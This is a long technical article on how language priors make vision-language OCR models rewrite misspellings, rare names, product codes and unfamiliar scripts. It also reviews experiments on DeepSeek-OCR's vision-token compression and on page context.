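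These rates don't predict how often the models would alter a document, because Cheng and colleagues designed the pictures to mislead and a scene gives stronger hints than a page of text. Two patterns in the results transfer better, and a language prior should produce both. Cheng and colleagues used DistilGPT2, a small language model that receives no images, to estimate how much more probable the correct spelling was than the printed one. Rewriting rose from 20% in the fifth of the pictures where this difference was smallest to 38% in the fifth where it was largest. Blurring the signs slightly increased rewriting in every model.

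Rewriting was more common in longer words, rising from 14% for words of four or five letters to 45% for words of ten or more. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when they asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read single scrambled words. It rewrote up to 10% of short words and none of the words with eight or more letters. The type of alteration probably explains the difference, since scrambling a long word moves many letters, whereas a small typo leaves most of the word intact.

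On document pages, the closest equivalent is CHAOS-Bench, which *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced. It makes two or three words on each page of an academic paper meaningless by changing one character in each, then measures how many of them a model transcribes as printed. HunyuanOCR-1.5 did best in that paper's comparison, preserving an average of 14.15% of the altered words per page. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), which presents another document model, reports a result 3.7 points higher. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured about 4% for Qwen3.5-2B and 2% for Qwen3-VL-2B. Training that included altered pages raised Qwen3.5-2B's result to 60%.

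These numbers seem to conflict with FaithC4, where even the weakest model copies about 90% of the scrambled words correctly. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. CHAOS-Bench also counts a word as lost if the model garbles it or skips that part of the page, and the untrained Qwen3-VL-2B is poor at parsing documents in general, so preserving 2% of the words doesn't mean it rewrote all the others. The size of the change probably matters too. In CHAOS-Bench, as with Smith and Smyth, only one letter contradicts the expected word, so the visual evidence against the prior is much weaker than it is for a scrambled word.

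Real misspellings are often this small. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, gives examples in which Qwen 3.6 corrects "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but leaves "permamentes" unchanged. An editor who found "permamentes" intact could wrongly conclude that the model had preserved the other misspellings.

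## Names, codes and other strings no dictionary holds

When a model changes "prbolem" to "problem", it at least outputs the word the writer meant. Surnames, serial numbers and foreign words are already correct, even when they look odd, so any change the language prior makes to them is an error. They also tend to be the strings people need most, since historians search archives by name and people look up products by number.

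The transcription error depends on what text the model's language prior favors instead. A rare surname often differs by only a letter or two from a common one, which the model may output in its place, while a code usually doesn't resemble any familiar string. A foreign word may look like a word in the language that dominates the model's training data.

### A surname, a code and a foreign word

Suppose a Uruguayan register lists a man with a Brazilian father as "Rodrigues", the Portuguese spelling of a name that is "Rodríguez" for nearly everyone else in the register. If the Spanish spelling is 200 times as common, the Smith and Smyth calculation favours "Rodrigues" when at least five more of the differing pixels match it than match "Rodríguez" on a scan with 75% of its pixels right (3⁵ = 243), or at least three more on a scan with 90% right (9³ = 729). On a clean page, the last letter and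 the accent make the spellings differ by far more pixels than that, so transcribing the name as "Rodríguez" would be a clear mistake, but checking it against a list of known surnames wouldn't catch the error.

Lee and colleagues give B0CNSR37BD as an example of an ASIN, Amazon's ten-character product identifier. If every letter and digit is equally likely at each position, the prior doesn't favor 0 over O, so a model has only the image to tell them apart and can't use context to correct a misread character. A system that gets 99% of single characters right will get only about 90% of ten-character codes right (0.99¹⁰), and it needs 99.9% accuracy on characters to reach 99% on codes. A prior can still cause errors if part of a code resembles a word. For example, a model might read TABEL as TABLE in the invented code KQ7TABEL4X.

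A model can misread a foreign word because its prior is inaccurate, even if it gives that prior no more weight than it should. Suppose a Spanish page contains the word "tres" (three) with a smudge on the s. The English word "tree" is one letter away, but it is so improbable on a Spanish page that an accurate prior would lead the model to read "tres". A model trained mostly on English may not have an accurate prior for Spanish pages, so it may read "tree" instead.

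The same can happen with whole alphabets. Coptic borrowed most of its letters from Greek and added a few of its own. In the Coptic word ϣⲏⲣⲉ ("son"), the last three letters have Greek counterparts. The first has none, though it looks a little like an omega. A model trained on a lot of Greek and very little Coptic might write "ωηρε", which isn't a word in either language.

### Pages of random letters

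*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* has the harshest test of unfamiliar strings. It compares 112 pages of natural English with documents of the same lengths made up of random strings, each two to ten mixed-case letters long, such as "qUtjpy". The researchers typeset both versions and scored each system's precision, roughly the share of its output that was correct.

| System | Type | Natural text (%) | Random text (%) |
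|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | Traditional | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | Specialised | 97.4 | 80.0 |
| GOT-OCR | Specialised | 98.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| SmolDocling | Specialised | 94.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 98.1 | 46.9 |
| dots.ocr | Specialised | 97.4 | 46.3 |
| HunyuanOCR | Specialised | 97.8 | 38.0 |
| Nougat | Specialised | 96.8 | 37.9 |
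| MinerU | Pipeline | 8.9 | 3.7 |

Almost every VLM in the table beats PaddleOCR-v5 on natural text, but all of them fall behind it on random text. DeepSeek-OCR drops even further when it compresses the page heavily.

MinerU failed for a different reason. It detects blocks of text and then reads each one, but on these pages the detector treated the whole image as a single block, which made the reading stage ineffective. MinerU failed almost as badly on natural English, so its scores reflect a layout problem and are not evidence about language priors. MinerU2.5-Pro, a later release, was among the most accurate systems in FaithC4.

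The VLMs vary widely. On random text, MonkeyOCR-3B scores less than 10 points below PaddleOCR-v5 but 42 points above HunyuanOCR. Size doesn't explain the differences, because SmolDocling, with 125 million parameters, does as well as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* treats the gap in accuracy between natural and random text as proof that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy under compression is "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". I think this goes too far. Even a reader who combined the image and the prior perfectly would do better on English than on gibberish, because expectations help identify ambiguous letters. Kopec and colleagues' system cut its errors by four-fifths this way, and it was certainly using the image. The gap combines the help a model gets from predictable text with the harm done by unfamiliar text, so it doesn't measure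 what share of the words on an ordinary page a model would have guessed without looking.

Random mixed-case text is also hard for two more mundane reasons. One is that c, o, s, v, w, x and z look the same in both cases except for their size. In English, a letter's position in the sentence nearly always shows its case, but in a random string the reader has to judge the letter's height. About 85% of random six-letter strings contain at least one of these letters. When DeepSeek-OCR transcribes "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus", it makes the W and C lowercase, but it also adds an i and a u that aren't on the page. PaddleOCR-v5 lost only 5 points on strings with the same ambiguity. The ambiguity may hurt a VLM more if it receives less visual detail, but it is unlikely to account for a drop of 50 points.

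The other reason is that random strings take more tokens. A decoder needs several tokens for "qCuYCXmor", as it does for "prbolem", while a line recogniser needs about as many steps for either string as for an English word of the same length. No one has run lower-case random pages through the same systems, or matched the two kinds of text by token count, so we don't know how much each factor contributes.

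FaithC4 offers a rough check, since its random words also break into many tokens but make up only about 4% of the words on otherwise normal pages. olmOCR-2-7B, which derives from Qwen2.5-VL, misreads 1.4% of these random words. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 46.9% precision is imperfect because olmOCR-2-7B had extra training on documents, but the difference is very large. A high token count per word therefore can't be the whole cause of the collapse. Mixed case and the lack of normal text on the page probably contribute too. For transcribing invoices, FaithC4 is the more relevant test, because a serial number on an invoice has ordinary words around it.

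### Product codes in compliance documents

Lee and colleagues also tested the systems on real codes. They collected 150 PDF documents about product compliance and asked each system to find the ASINs in them. Five general-purpose VLMs read the page images directly. In the other seven set-ups, an OCR system transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger language model, then picked the codes out of the text.

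The score is F1, which combines the share of real codes that a system found with the share of its answers that were correct. Only exact matches count, so a code with one wrong character counts as both a missed code and a false one.

| Reader | Set-up | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR, then language model | 99.1 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR, then language model | 98.4 |
| docTR | OCR, then language model | 96.1 |
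| Qwen3.5-4B | Direct | 93.8 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR, then language model | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR, then language model | 91.9 |
| Tesseract | OCR, then language model | 86.4 |
| Gemma4-E2B | Direct | 77.6 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR, then language model | 74.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | Direct | 68.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Direct | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Direct | 35.3 |

The median is 93.5% for the two-step systems and 68.6% for the direct ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two-step systems separate reading from understanding. These systems first copy out the characters, regardless of meaning, and then search for codes.

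This is good evidence for the two-step design, but weak evidence that VLMs misread codes. The two best readers are OCR-specialised VLMs, and no model appears in both set-ups. The direct models have four billion parameters or fewer, and they had to do a job that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the two-step set-up. A small model that overlooks a code, or returns some other number from the page, gets the same low score as one that reads a 0 as an O.

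A weak language prior does not guarantee good results either. Tesseract is among the readers least affected by random strings, ranking tenth of twelve for damage in FaithC4, yet its F1 here is 86.4%, 10 points below docTR's. If misread characters were its only problem, that score would correspond to reading about 98.5% of single characters correctly, so even a low character error rate can spoil a sizeable share of ten-character codes.

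The systems whose error rates rose most on FaithC4's random words also tended to do worst on the codes (a rank correlation of −0.76 across all twelve systems). Part of this correlation comes from the set-up, since the direct models are also the ones that random words disturb most. Within each set-up the correlation is about −0.6, which chance could easily produce in groups of only seven and five systems.

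### Names and numbers in a typewritten archive

For names, the best evidence comes from the Uruguayan archive whose misspellings Qwen 3.6 corrected inconsistently. The documents date mainly from the military dictatorship of 1973–1985, and historians use such records to identify its victims. In *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) marked 5,209 names, dates and identifiers on 175 pages and counted how many appeared exactly, accents included, anywhere in each system's output. The table averages their results by type of system and omits a second run of Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode.

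| Found exactly (%) | Traditional (4 systems) | Specialised (10) | General (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 60 | 86 | 86 |
| Organisations | 49 | 78 | 78 |
| Dates | 47 | 77 | 80 |
| Persons | 38 | 49 | 59 |
| Identifiers | 51 | 46 | 61 |

The VLMs' advantage over the traditional engines is large for places, organisations and dates, smaller for persons, and mixed for identifiers, where the specialised VLMs do slightly worse. A language prior would produce this pattern. It helps with countries and ministries, which an archive names repeatedly, and with dates, because there are only twelve months. It helps less with unfamiliar surnames and hardly at all with document numbers.

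Errors with accents could also explain part of the VLMs' lead. Mariño and colleagues found that docTR often got Spanish accents and the letter ñ wrong, errors that affect many names but few identifiers. When they allowed two wrong characters per string, docTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth. But accents can't explain the VLMs' lead on dates, where it is largest, because the Spanish names of the months have no accents.

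Missing text is a bigger worry. One page contains 375 of the marked strings, so a model that skips a long list, or gets stuck in a loop halfway through it, loses hundreds of names without misreading any. These losses are counted the same way as misreadings, and they would do the most damage in lists of people.

The averages also obscure the results of the best system, Qwen 3.6, which found 85% of the persons and 79% of the identifiers. docTR, the best traditional engine on both, found 53% and 70%. In reasoning mode, Qwen found only 59% and 58%. A good general-purpose VLM can therefore beat traditional engines even on strings where its prior should be of little use, but changing its settings can remove most or all of that advantage.

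This kind of count can't reveal the wrong names that replace the right ones. Allowing small errors makes this worse. "Rodríguez" differs from "Rodrigues" by two characters, so with a tolerance of two, the wrong surname would count as a successful recovery.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* gives examples of such replacements from the same archive. VLMs swapped one person's name for another's and one country for another, and the sentences still read naturally. Most of the affected words were clearly legible, so the prior seems to have overridden the image rather than resolved an ambiguity in it. In some lists of names, the models added people who weren't on the page. The researchers selected these examples by hand and don't say how often such errors occur, but in an archive of political repression even a rare invented name could be serious.

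### Foreign words and rare scripts

There is less evidence on foreign words. *When Low CER is Not Enough* gives several examples of Surya, an OCR-specialised VLM, transcribing an unclear Spanish word as an English one. Surya also corrected Spanish misspellings less often than the other VLMs did. The researchers suggest that a stronger prior for English could explain both results. If so, a model that leaves misspellings uncorrected in one language may do so only because its prior for that language is weak.

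Far more data exists on scripts. For *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) typeset short texts in 158 scripts and had 14 VLMs transcribe them. They counted a transcription as correct if its CER, ignoring spaces, was at most 5%. On clean images, the models averaged 87.6% correct for the Latin script, 60.0% for nine other widely used scripts, including Arabic, Greek and Chinese, and 2.3% for the remaining 148.

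When the models failed, they usually wrote in the wrong script. Averaged over scripts, 68.4% of the outputs were mainly in some other real script, 13.1% were debris such as repeated digits, and only 6.0% were empty. Many of the substitutions replaced a script with a better-known related one, such as Syriac with Arabic or Coptic with Greek. Others, such as Hebrew with Thai, are harder to explain by kinship or appearance.

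In most of these cases, I don't think the prior overrode the visual evidence. A model that never learned which shapes belong to which Coptic letters can't use the evidence on the page, so the prior fills in what the model can't read. An experiment with GPT-4.1 supports this. Kargaran and colleagues told the model the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image, but the hint made no difference to its accuracy in 125 of 149 scripts. Even without the hint, GPT-4.1 responded to every Ethiopic text in Ethiopic letters, but it transcribed none of them correctly.

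Chinese was the main exception. The hint raised accuracy there by more than 20 points because GPT-4.1 had been replacing rare characters with common ones that look similar, and the list ruled out many of the common ones. This is much closer to the case of Smith and Smyth, since the model could evidently tell the characters apart once the more familiar one was ruled out. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with Latin letters, as when a model reads the Icelandic þ as p.

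Whether a model can read a script seems to depend mostly on whether its training covered that script. On Thaana, the script of the Maldives, dots.ocr got 69% of the texts right and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got none. On Odia, from eastern India, Gemini got 82% right and dots.ocr got none. The benchmark includes no traditional recogniser. Tesseract would also produce Greek letters from a Coptic page if someone loaded its Greek character set, but that person would know they had chosen Greek.

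The models also differ in how visibly they fail. Averaged over scripts, 42% of dots.ocr's outputs were empty, so users can at least see which pages need to be transcribed another way. olmOCR-2 never returned an empty output, but 82% of its outputs were in the wrong script.

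## Experiments on how many vision tokens a page gets

A language prior should matter more when the decoder gets less information from the image. An experimenter can reduce that information by blurring the page or by passing fewer vision tokens for the same page to the decoder. DeepSeek-OCR is well suited to the second approach because the same model accepts a page at several image sizes, each with its own number of vision tokens.

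### How DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page

The Chinese company DeepSeek had more in mind than transcription when it built this model. A language model's computation grows roughly with the square of the length of its input, so long documents are expensive to process. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, proposed storing text as an image that needs fewer tokens than the text itself, which they call optical compression. The saving is

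compression ratio = text tokens in the correct transcription / vision tokens

The encoder has three stages. An 80-million-parameter network from SAM, an image-segmentation model, cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compares each patch mainly with its neighbours. Two convolutional layers then merge the results into one vector for every 16 patches. A 300-million-parameter network from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, updates each vector with information from all the others. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels starts as 4,096 patches and ends as 256 vision tokens. The merging comes before the CLIP stage because comparing all 4,096 patches with one another would take far more memory.

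Each vision token therefore corresponds to a square of 64 by 64 pixels, and the size of the image fixes the number of tokens:

| Mode | Image size (pixels) | Vision tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 512 × 512 | 64 |
| Small | 640 × 640 | 100 |
| Base | 1,024 × 1,024 | 256 |
| Large | 1,280 × 1,280 | 400 |

These figures are nominal. Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, counted 73 tokens in Tiny mode and 273 in Base. For very dense pages, a further mode, Gundam, combines a Base view of the whole page with two to nine enlarged tiles of 100 tokens each.

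### The claim of 97% at ten times compression

Wei and colleagues tested Tiny and Small on 100 English pages from the Fox benchmark, each with 600 to 1,300 text tokens. They report about 97% precision at compression ratios below 10 and about 60% near 20.

The 60% figure comes from only four pages, on which Tiny scored 59.1% at an average ratio of 19.7. The ratio alone doesn't determine the precision. At a ratio of 11.8, Tiny scored 93.8% on pages of 700–800 tokens, but Small scored only 89.8% on pages of 1,100–1,200 tokens, at the slightly lower ratio of 11.3. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer documents have more complicated layouts and that small images blur the letters. Layout seems to matter. When *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* reset the text of the Fox pages in a plain layout, Tiny's precision on pages of 1,200–1,300 tokens rose from 58.7% to 74.0%.

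The number of vision tokens a page needs depends on the document. On books, Wei and colleagues measured a normalised edit distance of 0.15 in Tiny mode and 0.04 in Base, where 0 is a perfect transcription. On newspapers, which have 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens per page, the distance was 0.94 in Tiny, 0.65 in Base and 0.12 in Gundam.

The Fox pages also contain ordinary English, which a decoder can partly predict. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't establish the same fidelity for source code, or for commercial models without DeepSeek-OCR's specialised training.

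### Natural and random text in each mode

Tiny mode encodes a page in 64 vision tokens and Base mode in 256, so a page with 1,250 text tokens has a compression ratio of 19.5 in Tiny and 4.9 in Base. At about four characters per text token, each vision token has to represent about 78 characters in Tiny, roughly a full line of print, and about 20 in Base.

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* tested three of the modes on its natural and random pages. The table gives precision on pages of 1,200–1,300 tokens and the average over all 112 pages.

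| Mode | Ratio at 1,250 tokens | Natural, 1,200–1,300 (%) | Random, 1,200–1,300 (%) | Natural, all (%) | Random, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 19.5 | 74.0 | 11.2 | 88.0 | 19.8 |
| Small | 12.5 | 91.9 | 33.5 | 95.2 | 42.1 |
| Base | 4.9 | 93.4 | 60.2 | 97.9 | 61.7 |

The ratios are exact only for the natural text. The random pages have the same lengths as the originals, but the paper doesn't specify whether length is measured in words or tokens. If it is measured in words, the random pages contain many more text tokens and their true ratios are higher.

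Without linguistic support, DeepSeek-OCR's performance falls from "approximately 90% to 20%", according to the paper's abstract, but this figure holds only for Tiny mode. In Base mode, precision falls from 98% to 62%, a smaller but still large drop.

Moving from Tiny to Base adds 10 points on natural text and 42 on random text. A language prior would produce this difference, because the decoder can make up for missing visual detail only when the text is predictable. Comparing the modes only on ordinary English would therefore greatly underestimate how much detail Tiny loses. However, natural text had little room to improve because its score was already close to the maximum. The extra tokens remove about five-sixths of the errors on natural text but only half of those on random text, so many of the errors on random text must have another cause.

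### Swapped and shuffled letters

The same study altered 5% or 10% of the words on the natural pages, either swapping two letters in each chosen word or shuffling all its letters. The table gives the average loss of precision compared with the unaltered pages.

| Alteration | Tiny (points) | Small (points) | Base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, 5% of words | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Shuffle, 5% of words | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
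| Swap, 10% of words | 9.9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shuffle, 10% of words | 11.3 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

If precision counts whole words, a model that misread only the altered words would lose at most 10 points in the 10% tests. Tiny loses 11.3 points after shuffling, so it must also misread some unaltered words, as in FaithC4. Base loses only about 4 points, so it must copy more than half of the altered words correctly. Tiny also loses the most points when absurd words replace normal ones.

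*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* takes the larger losses from shuffling as confirmation that the model relies on familiar letter order, but the evidence is thin. The difference between shuffling and swapping never exceeds 2 points, and in Base mode shuffling does slightly less harm. Like the rises in error rate in FaithC4, these losses don't measure how often the model rewrites the text.

The results for individual page lengths are less reliable than the averages. Only 12 of the 112 pages have more than 1,300 tokens. In the longest group, swapping letters in 5% of the words raised Small's precision from 14% to 61%, presumably because the model had failed on the unaltered text for some unrelated reason, such as getting stuck in a loop. The published breakdown by length for 5% shuffling also repeats the 10% figures in every row.

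### Why compression isn't the only cause

Most of Base mode's errors on random text probably have causes other than a lack of visual detail. Each vision token has to represent more characters on longer pages, so if detail were the main problem, precision should fall sharply as pages get longer. Base's precision on random text falls only from 63.5% on pages of 600–700 tokens to 60.2% on pages of 1,200–1,300. Tiny's falls from 26.8% to 11.2% over the same range, so a lack of detail does seem to limit Tiny. Unfamiliar letter sequences and confusion between upper and lower case are both plausible causes of Base's errors.

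Models that use far more vision tokens also do badly on random text. dots.ocr and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both score below 47% on the random pages, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-OCR in Base mode. Wei and colleagues report that the two models use an average of 3,949 vision tokens per page on another benchmark, though they may have used fewer on these plain pages because their token counts depend on image size. Heavy compression still can't explain their results. It makes a VLM more dependent on its language prior, but a VLM can depend heavily on that prior even without heavy compression.

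### Very long pages

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* tested where transcription breaks down completely, using five 5,000-word English stories generated by GPT-5.1. The researchers repeated each story until it reached about 20,000 tokens, then rendered passages from it as single images, increasing the length by 500 tokens each time. Precision fell to zero by 8,500 tokens in Tiny, Base and Large modes, and by 10,500 in Small.

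One story opens with a character called Lin Mian, who sees a phonograph in a bookstore on Xingfu Road. This is how Base mode transcribed the opening as the page grew longer:

| Text tokens on the page | Compression ratio | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 9.8 | Nearly correct, but with "Lin Man" and "Yingxiu Road" |
| 3,000 | 11.7 | A sentence about the growth of the Internet, then a bookstore on "Kingfisher Road" |
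| 3,500 | 13.7 | "The first time in the past", over and over |
| 8,000 | 31.3 | A remark that the text is a placeholder for an image |
| 8,500 and more | 33.2 and more | Table markup |

Yingxiu is a real town in Sichuan, and "Kingfisher" keeps the "ingf" of "Xingfu". The image evidently still had some influence on both, and the decoder completed them as something familiar. The loops and markup are obvious, but a reader of the 2,500-token version has no reason to doubt Yingxiu Road. The hardest errors to notice therefore appear well before the model collapses.

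In this example, the output was useless by 3,500 tokens, so the length at which precision reaches zero is a poor guide to how much text the model can transcribe. The output probably received some credit for common words that happened to be on the page.

The paper attributes the collapse to a limit on how much text a fixed grid of vision tokens can hold. But Large mode has six times as many vision tokens as Tiny and still reached zero at the same length. The cause could instead be the decoder, since DeepSeek-OCR was trained with a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, close to where three of the four modes failed. That wouldn't explain why Small lasted longer. The repeated stories may also have made loops more likely on the longest pages.

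### A limit that moves with image size

In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a limit on text length that depends on the number of vision tokens. They rendered passages of increasing length as images and transcribed them with DeepSeek-OCR at all four image sizes. Errors stayed near zero up to a certain length. Beyond it, the model transcribed some pages well and others of the same length badly. On still longer pages, the edit distance jumped above 0.6. With larger images, which have more vision tokens, this jump occurred at longer text lengths.

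To explain the unstable middle range, Zhuang and colleagues shifted each page against the patch grid in steps of two pixels. For nearly every badly transcribed page in this range, at least one position brought the edit distance below 0.05. The detail was in the image, but the model could use it only when the patch boundaries fell in favourable places. On pages beyond the collapse, no position helped. A user couldn't apply the method directly, because finding the best position requires the correct text.

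Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether the longest pages failed only because their letters became too small. They pasted short texts of under 5,000 characters and long ones of over 15,000 onto canvases of the same size, with letters equally large. The short texts were still transcribed better, and they concluded that the long ones exceeded the capacity of the vision tokens.

The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With equal letter sizes, a vision token that covers text represents about the same number of characters on either canvas, and the short texts leave more tokens blank. The failure must therefore involve the page as a whole. The encoder may lose information when it mixes the tokens, or the decoder may fail to track its position in a long output.

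The experiment also provides little evidence about unpredictable text. Zhuang and colleagues shuffled blocks of text so that the decoder couldn't rely on context, but each block of the novel they used, *Pride and Prejudice*, is a quarter of a chapter. Within a block, a decoder can predict words as well as it could before the shuffling.

### What a vision token could hold

Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested whether so few tokens can hold a page of text. They kept DeepSeek-OCR's decoder but replaced its image encoder with simpler ones that compress the text directly. They trained each encoder on 500,000 Wikipedia passages and measured how well the decoder reconstructed new passages of 1,000 tokens.

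The experiments measure perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability that the decoder assigns to the correct next token. The released model in Tiny mode has a perplexity of 1.77, or a probability of 56%. Further training on the Wikipedia passages lowers perplexity to 1.14, or 88%. A small convolutional encoder that starts from the text reaches 1.01, or 99%, with 65 tokens.

About 65 vectors can represent a 1,000-token English passage almost perfectly, so Tiny's losses must come largely from the small image and from what the encoder extracts from it. The convolutional encoder needs text as input, so it cannot be used on a scan. But the result suggests that a better vision encoder could make transcription more faithful without using more tokens. The result applies only to predictable prose, because the decoder received the correct preceding text at every step and its language prior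 could help with every encoder.

### Later systems

DeepSeek's next model drops the two smallest budgets. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) gives every page 256 vision tokens, plus 144 for each of up to six enlarged crops, for a maximum of 1,120. It replaces the CLIP stage with a small language model and keeps the decoder's design. The overall score on OmniDocBench, a benchmark of varied document pages, improved from 87.4 to 91.1. Errors on newspapers increased slightly, with edit distance rising from 0.131 to 0.139, which Wei, Sun and Li attribute partly to the limit on vision tokens.

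Wei, Sun and Li report no tests on altered or random text. FaithC4 included DeepSeek-OCR-2, which misread more of the scrambled words than most systems did but rarely restored the original words.

How a system reduces its tokens matters, as well as how many it keeps. In *Carry the Fine Print*, Huang, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested several methods of discarding half the vision tokens in OvisOCR2, another OCR-specialised VLM, on 1,651 pages. Their own method ranks the tokens by importance and adds information from the discarded ones to their neighbours.

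| Vision tokens kept | Text edit distance | Outputs that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.025 | 10 |
| Half, by Huang and colleagues' method | 0.027 | 15 |
| Half, by shrinking the image | 0.034 | 29 |
| Half, by RTPrune, an earlier method | 0.436 | 347 |

When a version of Huang and colleagues' method that leaves the image size unchanged keeps only a quarter of the tokens, its edit distance rises to 0.136. With half the tokens, most of the remaining loss is in formulas and tables. Huang and colleagues point out that a decimal point or superscript takes up little space but can change a number or formula. A language prior also does little to restore a missing decimal point. Because the benchmark has no altered words, it is unclear from the score of 0.027 on ordinary prose whether the remaining tokens still conveyed every letter or the decoder filled some in.

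Systems that weren't built for optical compression may need many more tokens. *EfficientPosterGen* (2026), which describes a system for making posters from papers, found that the rendered text was recognized almost perfectly only at a resolution where the image used more tokens than the text. *PaperScorer* (2026) tested a general-purpose VLM on research papers by tiling ten pages into one image, which cut the vision tokens by 63%. The share of the text that the VLM could transcribe verbatim fell from about 80% to 30%. Yet when a version was trained to predict whether a conference would accept the paper, its accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%, so good performance on such a task is not evidence that the model can still read the words.

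## Experiments on page context and prompt wording

The probability a model assigns to a word can depend on the sentence around it, the subject of the page and the prompt, as well as on the word's spelling. In the parish register, a blurred "Smyth" becomes much more probable if the same family appears two lines up in clear ink. Such context often helps, but it can also cause a model to misread a clearly printed word.

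### Absurd words in ordinary sentences

To test how the surrounding sentence affects transcription, *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* replaced key words on its 112 natural pages with absurd ones. In one sentence about a periodical, "published" became "breadboxed", "issues" became "whispers", "Speaker" became "Squeaker" and "repeated" became "rebound". DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

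These two errors probably have different causes. "Square" fits the sentence no better than "Squeaker", but it is a much more common word with the same first three letters. "Rebound" is a common word, although the paper calls it non-existent, and the rarer "rebroadcast" is more probable only because the sentence is about publishing.

The absurd words lowered precision by an average of 11.3 points in Tiny mode, 3.7 in Small and 0.6 in Base. Tiny gives the decoder the fewest vision tokens, and its loss grew from 2.4 points on pages of 600–700 tokens to 19.7 on pages of 1,200–1,300, where each vision token has to represent about twice as much text. The model therefore seems to rely on sentence context mainly when it has little visual detail.

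Some of the loss may come from spelling rather than sentence context, because "breadboxed" is an unfamiliar string as well as an absurd verb. The paper also doesn't give the share of words replaced. Still, Base lost far less here than when the researchers shuffled the letters in 10% of the words. With enough visual detail, DeepSeek-OCR copied real words in absurd places fairly well and had more trouble with misspelled ones.

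### Real words in the wrong order

To test word order separately from spelling, Karamolegkou and colleagues left every word intact and changed only the order. They swapped neighbouring words, reversed whole paragraphs and, at the most extreme, shuffled all the words within each sentence. Even then, no VLM's median CER rose by more than 0.62 points in Greek or 1.65 in Arabic. Because scrambling letters increased errors far more, they conclude that the prior most strongly affects words and spelling rather than sentence order.

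Base mode's small loss on absurd words fits this conclusion. But shuffling a sentence leaves much of its context in place. A page about a siege still contains "wall", "army" and "gate", so a model can predict that those words will appear, even if it can't predict where. Ancient Greek also has flexible word order, because endings mark each word's role, so a shuffled sentence is less strange than it would be in English. The models may also have been poor at predicting Ancient Greek sentences even in their normal order. The result shows that these VLMs don't need normal word order to transcribe legible words, but they may still use the subject of the page.

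### Errors on words nobody altered

In FaithC4, which alters about 5% of the characters on otherwise ordinary pages, Lee and colleagues found more errors on the unaltered words as well. The table gives the share of these words that some of the systems got wrong on English pages.

| System | Original pages (%) | Scrambled pages (%) | Look-alike pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.34 | 7.89 | 7.56 |
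| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.42 | 3.76 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40 | 2.93 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35 | 2.18 | 2.01 |
| docTR | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Tesseract | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Scrambling multiplies Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate by 7.3, the largest increase among the general-purpose VLMs, and that of the specialised olmOCR-2 by about 9. Lee and colleagues infer that a few altered words can disrupt the transcription of a whole page. This is plausible for an autoregressive decoder, since it uses each wrong word as input when predicting the next.

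However, much of the increase may come from how the errors were counted. To assign an error to a word, a scorer has to align the output with the reference and know which words in the reference were altered. Lee and colleagues don't describe how they did this. If a scorer assigns an error on a scrambled word to the word next to it, the error looks like spill-over.

Another of their experiments gives a rough check. They highlighted one word on each of 500 pages in yellow and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word, so there was nothing to align. It failed to copy 30.8% of the scrambled words exactly, whereas the full-page count has it misreading only 3.95%. If the single-word rate also applied to full pages, it would predict the following number of errors on altered words:

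| Alteration | Altered words per page | Not copied exactly in single-word test (%) | Predicted errors per page | Extra errors counted on all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 44 | 30.8 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| Look-alike | 46 | 37.2 | 17.2 | 15.7 |
| Random | 25 | 23.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The last two columns are close in all three rows, so errors on the altered words alone could explain nearly all of the increase. The match may be partly coincidence, because finding a highlighted word is a different task from transcribing a page, and the model got 3.6% of the highlighted words wrong even when they were unaltered.

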